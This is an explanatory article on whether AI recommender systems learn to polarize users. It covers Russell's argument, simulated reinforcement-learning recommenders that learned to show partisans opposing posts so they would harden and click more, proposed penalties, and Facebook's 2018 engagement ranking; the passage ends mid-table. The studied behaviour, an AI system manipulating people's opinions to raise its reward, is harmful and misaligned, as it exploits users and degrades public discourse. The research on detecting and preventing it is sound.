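# AI Agents That Optimize for Polarization Rather Than Any Particular Belief

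## What it means for an AI system to aim at division

Polarization occurs when groups move further apart in their opinions or come to dislike each other more. Most research on AI and polarization concerns social media, where software decides which posts each person sees, but the same questions arise for automated accounts that post on their own and for language models trained to win an audience. People may reward any of these systems for gaining attention or influence. If division increases either one, a system might earn the most reward by dividing people, and its reward would be the same whichever side each person ended up on.

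An AI system that optimizes for polarization aims to widen the gap between two camps, whatever either camp believes. This differs from ordinary propaganda, which is meant to make the audience believe something in particular. It is hard to establish whether any AI system has learned to aim at division, since a system can also divide people by accident or on a human's orders.

### Engagement, reward and planning horizon

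A recommender system is software that picks and orders what each user sees. Platforms mostly sort by predicted engagement, meaning the user actions they can count. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists clicks, likes, comments and shares; time spent is another common measure. Engagement is an imperfect guide to what people value because it records behavior. Someone may click on a post that angers them and later regret it.

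Most large recommenders work one step at a time. A model predicts how likely the user is to respond to each candidate item, and the system shows the items with the highest scores. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, a paper from the image-sharing company Pinterest, contrast these "greedy" models with reinforcement learning, training in which a system learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number that designers attach to outcomes, for instance one point for a click. At each step the system observes a state (roughly, what the user has recently seen and done), recommends something, collects a reward and arrives at a new state that depends partly on what it recommended. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected value of

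r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. It largely determines the planning horizon, which is how far into the future the system takes rewards into account.

A made-up example shows why the horizon matters. Suppose one kind of post gets a click 40 percent of the time, today and at every later step. Another kind gets a click only 10 percent of the time, but seeing it once changes the user, who clicks 60 percent of the time from then on. In an endless session with discount factor γ, the familiar post is worth 0.4/(1 − γ) and the user-changing post 0.1 + 0.6γ/(1 − γ). The two are equal at γ = 0.6. Below that, the system does best to serve people as they are, and above it, to change them first, though nobody told it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*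 (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about addiction. A recommender cannot addict anyone in a single step, but a capable one that optimizes over many steps could try.

Changing the user would then be an instrumental strategy, one that serves another goal and has no value for its own sake. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) state that for an event to be an instrumental goal, the system must be able to cause it and it must raise the system's expected reward. When the event is a change in users' opinions, they call the result user tampering.

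Ben Ayed and colleagues write that reinforcement learning, which lets a recommender look ahead, "remains scarce" on the largest platforms, partly because a system must choose among hundreds of millions of items. Their own system optimized over a single session, and in a live test it raised the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81 percent. In late 2024, the Chinese video company Kuaishou gave a fifth of the users of its short-video feed a system that looks further ahead, by learning the long-run value of relationships between viewers and authors. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that this system raised average watch time by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. These gains in viewing do not show whether anyone's opinions changed. A single session is probably too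 short to change many people's politics, so a system like Kuaishou's is more relevant here, even though its measured gains are tiny.

### Two kinds of polarization

Ideological polarization is a divergence of beliefs and opinions across issues. Researchers measure it by placing people on a scale according to their answers to policy questions, then computing either how spread out the whole population is or how far apart the averages of two groups are.

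Affective polarization concerns feelings and is usually measured with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate their own party and the other party from 0 to 100. A person who rates their own party 75 and the other 25 has a gap of 50 points. Stray and colleagues combine this gap with a question about how comfortable people are having friends from the other side. They estimate that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the last four decades, or about 24 points in all. They regard disagreement as a basic feature of democracy that becomes a problem when it hardens into loyalty to one's own group and hostility to the other.

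Ideological and affective polarization need not move together. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a thesis on recommenders that change their users, cites two findings. In one, from 2018, exposure to opposing views increased ideological polarization. In the other, a 2021 experiment by Levy, affective polarization fell among Facebook users who saw more of the opposing side. A system could plausibly look polarizing on one measure and harmless on the other, so anyone making a claim about it has to specify the measure.

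### Moving opinions and spreading them apart

Suppose ten people hold opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, five at −0.2 and five at 0.2. A persuader who moves all ten people 0.4 to the right raises the group's mean but leaves its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, unchanged. A polarizer raises the variance by pushing each person further out on the side they are already on.

| | Positions | Mean | Variance | Distance between camps |
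|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | five at −0.2, five at 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| After persuasion | five at 0.2, five at 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| After polarization | five at −0.8, five at 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.6 |

Persuasion changes the mean opinion without changing the variance. Polarization multiplies the variance by sixteen, but an observer who tracked only average opinion would miss it because the mean stays at zero. Reversing the sign of every opinion, which swaps left and right, changes the sign of any nonzero mean but leaves the variance the same. A reward that depends on variance therefore favors neither side.

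Real campaigns are rarely this simple. Suppose a one-sided message reaches only the five people who already lean right and moves them from 0.2 to 0.8. The mean rises to 0.3 and the variance rises to 0.25. Ordinary propaganda can polarize a population when it persuades only one camp, so a rise in variance does not show that anybody wanted division.

Variance also doesn't capture a form of polarization that political scientists call sorting. If the original ten people are split into two parties, each with a three-to-two mix of opinions, the party averages are only 0.08 apart. If four people then change party so that everyone in each party agrees, the averages are 0.4 apart, although no one has changed their mind. A recommender could contribute to sorting by showing people which party shares their views.

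### Russell's argument

Much of the worry about recommenders that divide people for gain goes back to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he considered an algorithm that maximizes the probability that users click on what it shows them. "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," he wrote, rather than to learn what people like. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he named a resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

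A recommender can get more clicks from predictable users because it chooses what to show them. Imagine a moderate who clicks on half of all left-wing posts and half of all right-wing posts, and a partisan who clicks on 90 percent of one kind and 10 percent of the other. Given an equal mix, both click half the time. Once the recommender can predict their habits, it can get a click from the partisan nine times in ten but from the moderate only five. Left-wing and right-wing partisans yield the same number of clicks, so on Russell's account the system has an incentive to push people toward the extremes but not toward one side in particular.

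Russell made the case in *Wired* in August 2019 with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg. According to a summary by his research center at Berkeley, *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), the article argued that feed algorithms that use reinforcement learning, together with bots that amplify targeted messages, had increased political radicalism, and that a body like the American drug regulator should test such algorithms before release. Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* also says that these algorithms will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour", but it is more careful than the book about the political effect, saying only that this may be contributing to polarization. His *If We Succeed* (2022) treats the problem as a general one for machines that serve human preferences.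 Because preferences change with experience, a machine might gradually mold them into ones that are easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does.

An early challenge to the argument came in an April 2021 forum discussion, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, which opens with the passage from the book. The poster accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. They argued that changing people is hard, and that the benefit of doing so would probably be indistinguishable from noise, or far smaller than the benefit of showing people what they already want to click.

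Another difficulty is that many deployed systems lack the "long-term objective" the essay describes. An algorithm that maximizes only the next click gains nothing from making a user more predictable next month. Carroll and colleagues offer a partial reply. Engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust even short-sighted systems and may keep the versions that earn the most, which could favor long-term influence that no single training run was optimizing for.

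### By-product, operator's choice or learned means

Lawyers and philosophers commonly distinguish between side effects and means. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the distinction with Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car with it. Bob knew the car would burn, but that was not why he lit the fire. He would still light it if the car were going to burn anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay him regardless.

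Division linked to an AI system may be like Alice's car, a by-product of pursuing something else. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a full account of how this could happen. Systems learn to predict clicks, shares and viewing time. Fast emotional reactions are the easiest to predict, so feeds fill with material that provokes them, including hostility toward other groups. Users notice what gets a response and post more of it, and their posts become new training data. To support this explanation, a researcher would have to show that divisive content gets engagement when people see it, and that the system would keep showing it even if nobody's opinions changed.

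Sometimes a human operator has chosen to divide people. The evidence then comes mainly from people's instructions, internal messages and payments, or from accounts that post for opposing sides but trace back to one organization, as in Russia's two-sided operations. An AI system may write or distribute the material, but the plan is the operator's. A harder case is a company that discovers its ranking divides people and keeps it for the revenue. Some legal traditions would call this indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what a person directly wants. Ward and colleagues leave indirect intent out of their definition, so under it the division is still a by-product, though the company may well be to blame for it.

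The remaining possibility is that the system learned division as a means to something else. This requires that the system gains from division and would drop the divisive behavior without that gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans express this requirement as a comparison between the policy a recommender learned and the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect users' later preferences. By their definition, the recommender exploits user tampering if the two policies ever recommend different things in the same state. The definition covers any change in preferences, including a new taste for cooking videos, so anyone claiming polarization must also show that the difference lies in content that drives people apart.

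An incentive alone does not meet this standard. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may never act on an incentive because it had too little data or training, and that a system trying out actions at random may manipulate someone by accident. High engagement is also weak evidence. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can earn the same watch time by matching each user's taste or by showing everybody addictive content.

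One participant in the 2021 forum discussion asked whether training would still select a model that shows as much extreme political content if that content did not make users more predictable. The participant guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. If so, the incentive Russell described could be real without explaining anything about existing feeds.

Finding out whether a live platform's recommender aims at division requires access to the system and its training, which outsiders seldom get. Companies keep their recommenders secret and, as Carroll and colleagues observe, have little reason to permit research that might embarrass them. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore tested Russell's argument on simulated users, whose reactions to each recommendation they could set.

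## A simulated recommender that learned to polarize its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (first version 2021, final version 2023) built a recommender that shows a simulated user thirty political posts in a row and earns a point for every click. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. In the simulation, seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on posts from their own, and the recommender learned to exploit this in both left-wing and right-wing users.

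### The decision process and the hidden opinion

The simulation is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

| Part | In the simulation |
|---|---|
| State | Six counts: how many posts from each source the user has seen, and how many of them the user clicked on |
| Action | Recommend a left-wing, centrist or right-wing post |
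| Reward | 1 for a click, 0 otherwise |
| Transitions | The count of posts shown goes up by one; the count of clicks goes up too if the user clicks |
| Discount factor | 0.999 |

With a discount factor this close to 1, a click on the thirtieth post is worth about 97 percent as much as a click on the first, so the recommender loses almost no reward by waiting for later clicks.

A record of clicks doesn't show why people clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of Alice and Bob, two students who have just joined a platform. Both have seen the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them, so the recommender's records for them are identical. Alice follows politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appeared in the photos, so Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. To account for this difference, the model includes another variable,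 θ, for the user's opinions, preferences and interests. The recommender never observes θ. In the simulation, θ consists of the user's chances of clicking on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing post.

### When changing the user becomes useful

A causal influence diagram uses arrows to show which things directly influence others, with separate symbols for an agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Even when such a path exists, whether the agent has the incentive depends on the specific probabilities and rewards.

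The diagram for a recommender contains two kinds of path:

- recommendation → recorded clicks → reward
- recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → later reward

Designers want the recommender to use the shorter path, finding posts that people will click on. User tampering takes the path through opinions. Designers cannot easily close that path by deleting an arrow, because what people read affects what they think, and what they think affects what they click on. The recommender also needs the record of clicks to learn from. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore regard the possibility of tampering as built into this kind of system. They call tampering "learnable" if changing the user would bring in more reward, whether or not a particular recommender learns to do it.

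Suppose, for example, that a moderate user clicks on half of the posts in their usual feed. They would click on only 30 percent of posts from the opposing side, but seeing three of them turns the user into a partisan who clicks on 80 percent of posts from their own side. Over a session of h posts, a recommender that keeps showing the usual feed would average 0.5h clicks. One that starts with the three opposing posts and then shows posts from the user's own side would average 0.9 + 0.8(h − 3).

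| Posts in session | Clicks if left alone | Clicks if polarized first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 22.5 |

Showing the opposing posts loses 0.6 clicks in total, and every later post gets an extra 0.3, so the recommender makes up the loss at the fifth post. Tampering increases total clicks only in sessions longer than five posts. The gain is the same for a left-leaning user shown right-wing posts and a right-leaning user shown left-wing ones. A recommender that counts only the next click would never show the opposing posts, because each gets 0.3 clicks while an ordinary post gets 0.5.

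### What the agent learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender on five simulated users, one picked at random for each session.

| User | Clicks on left-wing posts | Clicks on centrist posts | Clicks on right-wing posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

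Whenever a partisan sees a post from the other side, whether or not they click on it, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. That chance cannot exceed 75 percent, and centrists do not change.

In this simulation, even a slight hardening of the user's opinion gives the recommender an incentive to tamper, provided the effect lasts. Showing the strong-left user one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks. If the other 29 posts are all left-wing, they would bring in 11.6 clicks, so the recommender gains clicks overall if that single post raises the user's clicking by more than about 2.6 percent. The threshold is this low because the simulation assumes that the effect lasts.

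The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state and corrects the estimates as rewards come in. Companies that use reinforcement learning mostly rely on a version with neural networks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the plain version because it provably converges on the best policy.

They then ran 10,000 test sessions with each user. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The same three phases appeared with users not included in the training, including one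 who began with a 50 percent chance of clicking on left-wing posts and 5 percent for everything else.

The middle phase is the best evidence that the recommender polarized users as a means to an end. Once it had identified a left-wing user, showing right-wing posts made sense only because of their effect on that user. By contrast, opposing posts had no effect on centrists, and the recommender mostly showed them the centrist posts they already liked.

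Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a crude one that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever source has had the most clicks per post. They report that the two earned "similar cumulative rewards". The crude recommender also polarizes partisans by accident, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side. Still, a company would have gained little from polarizing users deliberately. The researchers find the small gain worrying because the recommender learned to tamper with users every time they retrained it, even though a policy without deliberate polarization would have done about as well.

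### Other simulated recommenders

A recommender may learn to change its users even if its designers train it to maximize only the next reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more right away, but cooperating raises the next reward by a full point. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should always defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, because those that happened to cooperate scored better and got copied.

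The researchers then put an outer loop around a toy news recommender that had to predict clicks. In the simulation, showing users a topic always increases their interest in it, and users who like what they see return more often. The recommenders with the outer loop learned to predict clicks more accurately and changed users' interests more. When accuracy was above 60 percent, they also changed interests more than equally accurate recommenders without the loop. This is some experimental evidence that repeated retraining can favor long-term influence even in short-sighted systems. The experiment does not show polarization, because Krueger and colleagues measured how far users' interests moved without measuring how far apart they ended up, and the audience usually shrank to a single type of user.

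Tampering can even move users toward the same tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated a group of users who started with similar tastes and whose choices became more predictable if their tastes moved into certain regions, a setup close to what Russell had in mind. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning moved the users strongly toward one of those regions, and a short-sighted one moved them less far in the same direction. Two camps would presumably have formed only if different users had ended up in different regions.

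Matthew Sparr's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, includes what he calls a polarization agent. The agent earned a point only when a user clicked on a far-left or far-right post, and it divided its users dramatically. It did not favor either side, because it could earn points on both. Sparr designed the reward to push users toward the extremes, as a demonstration of deliberate manipulation.

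The same experiment included an agent that earned a point for any click, and its behavior is better evidence of whether division emerges by itself. Opinions in Sparr's simulation run from −1 to 1. A post less than one unit away from a user's position draws the user closer, and a post further away repels them. The click-rewarded agent could therefore have pushed people toward the extremes, but on average it recommended no far-left or far-right posts.

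| Agent | Share of posts clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for clicks on extreme posts | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for clicks on posts near the center | 51% | 23% |

The ordinary agent's users gathered around two moderate positions, about −0.5 and 0.25. Sparr notes that one could call this an increase in polarization, because the average distance between users grew, but fewer of them held extreme views.

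The difference from Kasirzadeh and Evans probably comes from how the two simulations model clicks. In Sparr's, the chance of a click depends mainly on how close the post is to the user's own position, so users do not click more as they become more extreme. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, strongly partisan users click more. That assumption creates the incentive to polarize, and reinforcement learning just learns to exploit it.

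### Attempts to remove the incentive

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it would not benefit from any change it had caused. This "context swapping" largely worked in their simple tests but not in the news recommender.

Carroll and colleagues proposed penalizing a recommender for changing users' preferences. They first train a model on records of past recommendations and choices, and use it to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then give the recommender three scores. The first is ordinary engagement. The other two measure how much the same items would have appealed to users with their initial preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. They train the penalized recommender on all three scores, weighted equally.

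| Recommender | Engagement | Appeal to users as they were | Appeal to users after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender made users highly engaged with things that would not have appealed to them before. The penalty largely prevented this, and it worked nearly as well when the researchers trained the recommender on predicted users instead of the original simulated ones. It reduced engagement by about 30 percent, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalized recommender therefore got less engagement than the short-sighted one, and a company that cared only about engagement would have no reason to adopt it.

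It is also difficult to decide which changes in preference to penalize. People's tastes change for good reasons, and random recommendations are only a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalize harmless changes. They also had to assume they knew how users choose items based on their preferences, which would be hard to establish for real people.

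Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to remove the incentive without deciding which opinions people ought to have. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, and suggest political beliefs as an example. Their agent learns from a reward calculated as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action. If the default in the break-even example is to leave the user alone, the calculation assumes the user stays a moderate who clicks on half of all later posts. Polarizing them first then earns 0.9 + 0.5(h − 3) clicks, which is 0.6 fewer than leaving them alone, however long the session lasts.

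The method removes the agent's incentive to change people's opinions, but the agent may still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need opinions to be "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think for themselves, but proving that a system is stable remains an open problem. Beyond a single step, experiments also cannot determine the quantity the modified reward depends on, so designers would have to trust a model of how users behave.

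Kasirzadeh and Evans concluded that there was no quick fix. They considered rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of each user's tastes, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user. But the recommender would then keep showing few political posts to a user who had independently become interested in politics. In 2021 they wrote that a news or social media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning was "either unsafe, or almost certainly commercially unviable". By 2023 they were suggesting a system in which one component predicts what the user will like without planning ahead, and others use reinforcement learning to serve people such as the creators of the posts. This might help, though recommenders that didn't plan ahead also changed their users in the other simulations.

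Later work has made the problem look harder. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process to cases where people's preferences change and an AI system can influence them. It compares eight definitions of what such a system should aim for. Each either risks allowing unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical.

### Whether opposing posts harden opinion

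The strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans found works only if people react to the other side's posts by becoming more partisan. They based this assumption mainly on a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the opposing side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change was not statistically significant. If only one side reacts this way, a recommender gains by provoking only that side, so it no longer has an equal incentive to polarize left and right.

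Other experiments did not find this hardening. In Levy's Facebook experiment, hostility to the other party fell, but political opinions did not measurably change. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three survey experiments in which people read information that went against their views, and found no evidence that anyone's views hardened. Hardening may happen to some people in some settings, but it does not seem to be a general rule.

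The recommender takes longer to break even if tampering has a weaker effect. Suppose the three opposing posts in the break-even example harden only a share q of users and leave the rest unchanged. The recommender then breaks even at 3 + 2/q posts, which is 23 posts if one user in ten hardens and 203 if one in a hundred does. If opposing posts make people less partisan and less inclined to click, it never breaks even.

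People may also move toward what they see. Krueger and colleagues built their news recommender on this assumption, citing evidence that people who have seen a fake news story find it more believable afterward. If so, a recommender could make partisans more extreme by showing them more of their own side's posts, which they already like to click on. It would not have to give up any clicks at the start, so even a system that never plans ahead might do it.

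### Whether deployed recommenders plan ahead

Most recommenders in use today do not appear to plan far ahead. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that reinforcement learning methods "remain largely experimental and are not yet widely deployed in production systems". Researchers are trying to optimize for longer-term outcomes such as satisfaction and retention, but these are hard to learn from because feedback on them is sparse and late. This agrees with what Ben Ayed and colleagues (2025) wrote about the largest platforms.

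There are exceptions, including systems that Pinterest and Kuaishou have tried on real users. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues were already citing reinforcement learning work led by YouTube and Meta, and large performance gains on real platforms. They added that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation happens in practice.

A recommender can also polarize people without planning ahead. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a model in which each user has an opinion between 0 and 1. The recommender shows content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, and each recommendation moves the user a fixed fraction of the way toward what they saw. If that fraction is a tenth, users who start at 0.4 and 0.6 are at about 0.14 and 0.86 after ten recommendations, and at 0.05 and 0.95 after twenty. The recommender only matches content to people's current opinions, and the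 polarization is a by-product. It would show the same content to someone at 0.6 even if no content could change their opinion, so this is not user tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition.

In this model, mixing in some random content keeps opinions away from the extremes but also lowers engagement, because the simulated users engage only with content they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that real people also respond to posts that offend or enrage them.

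## Facebook's 2018 change to reward comments and reshares

In January 2018, Facebook began favoring posts it expected people to discuss with each other. Posts that offend or enrage people often start discussions, and within about a year publishers and political parties were telling the company that its new ranking rewarded attacks. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this episode because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed many internal documents in 2021.

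### The announcement

Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, explained the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook already used the number of reactions, comments and shares to decide how high to place a post. It would now also predict which posts people would want to talk about with their friends, and rank them higher. Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from publishers and businesses. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting.

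Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and presented this as a sacrifice. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes another, less public motive, based on internal documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

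### How a post earned points

Staff called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and assigned each kind of interaction a point value. According to Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they settled on the values in little more than a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post after getting more feedback.

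A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, so a short insult could earn as many points as a condolence. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

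To rank a feed, the system had to predict these interactions before they happened. In simplified form, a post's score for one user was

score = closeness × (1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 5 × P(plain reshare) + 30 × P(significant comment) + …)

where P is the predicted probability of each action. The real formula drew on at least 10,000 pieces of data, but it gave these probabilities more weight than other factors, according to a *Washington Post* report that Stars and Stripes (2021) republished.

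Suppose 1,000 people read a calm post about a local park, and another 1,000 read an argumentative post about immigration. The counts below are invented, but the point values are Facebook's. All the interactions are between friends, so they get full weight.

| Interaction | Points each | Calm post: number | Calm post: points | Quarrelsome post: number | Quarrelsome post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
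| Likes | 1 | 150 | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| Reaction emojis | 5 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| Plain reshares | 5 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 6 | 180 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Total | | 170 | 400 | 120 | 1,480 |

The quarrelsome post gets fewer interactions but 3.7 times as many points, almost entirely because of its comments. If all the people arguing were strangers, the multiplier of 0.3 would cut its score to 444, which is still higher than the calm post's score. A left-wing post and a right-wing post that started the same argument would score the same.

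The ranking also included a component called "downstream MSI", which made a post more likely to appear in someone's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

### What Facebook's researchers heard and found

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the most divisive material was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 things that white people supposedly tend to say. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so it had its own reasons to object, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint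 seriously.

That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. After examining 13 other popular publishers and sites, the researcher found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Other staff concluded that giving reshares heavy weight amplified angry voices, and that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts.

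The complaints from political parties appear in an internal report from April 2019, written after a Facebook team visited several European countries. One Polish party's social media managers estimated that their posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative, and they attributed the shift to the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

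Parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, so independent data are useful. Dominik Batorski, whose company Sotrender analyzes social media, examined Polish parties' official pages for the *Washington Post*. He found that negative posts became more likely to be shared widely after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, then the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis also didn't cover pages without formal ties to the parties, where much of the fighting happened. It supports the claim that Facebook rewarded negativity more than before, but only partly supports the claim that parties changed their behavior in response.

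The reward may also have helped some parties more than others. Mainstream European parties complained that radical ones had gained outsize influence on Facebook. Poland's far-right Confederation had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, though it held only 11 seats in parliament. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes research finding that local Republican groups in the United States gained significantly more engagement after the change, even though Democratic groups posted more often. The timing alone doesn't prove that the ranking caused this, but a formula with no political criteria can still favor one side if that side's supporters comment and share more.

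### Proposed fixes and Facebook's reply

In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions). Early tests showed that reducing it for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

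Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other kinds of posts. She wrote afterward that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This condition resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which kept the best-scoring versions of a recommender. Facebook's managers were selecting rankings by their effect on engagement, so rankings that spread divisive posts could survive because they kept engagement high. The documents do not show that any ranking survived because it had changed users' opinions.

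Staff also reduced the value of the angry emoji. It began at 5 points like other reactions, later fell to 1.5, and from about October 2020 earned nothing. With angry reactions worth nothing, the quarrelsome post in the example above would lose 200 points if all its reactions were angry. It would still have 1,280 points, more than three times the calm post's score, because its comments add far more points than its reactions. The same set of revisions aimed to stop counting some "bad interactions", such as deleted comments and single-character comments, but ordinary hostile comments would presumably still have counted.

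"Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the *Journal*. He said partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Zuckerberg called it illogical to think the company would deliberately promote anger for profit, because advertisers do not want their ads next to angry content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage.

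Stone replied to a broader claim than the one Facebook's researchers had made. They had found that the ranking rewarded hostile posts, which could be true even if the ranking had little effect on how divided people were. Measuring that effect required experiments on users.

### Experiments during the 2020 election

Meta and a group of outside academics ran several experiments on consenting American users around the 2020 presidential election. Under their agreement, Meta could reject research questions or designs only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and could not block the results. Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the research rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

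Three experiments, each lasting about three months, compared altered feeds with Facebook's usual one. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Guess also led an experiment that removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced how often people saw posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

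| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on what people saw on Facebook | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds; uncivil content fell by almost half | No significant change |
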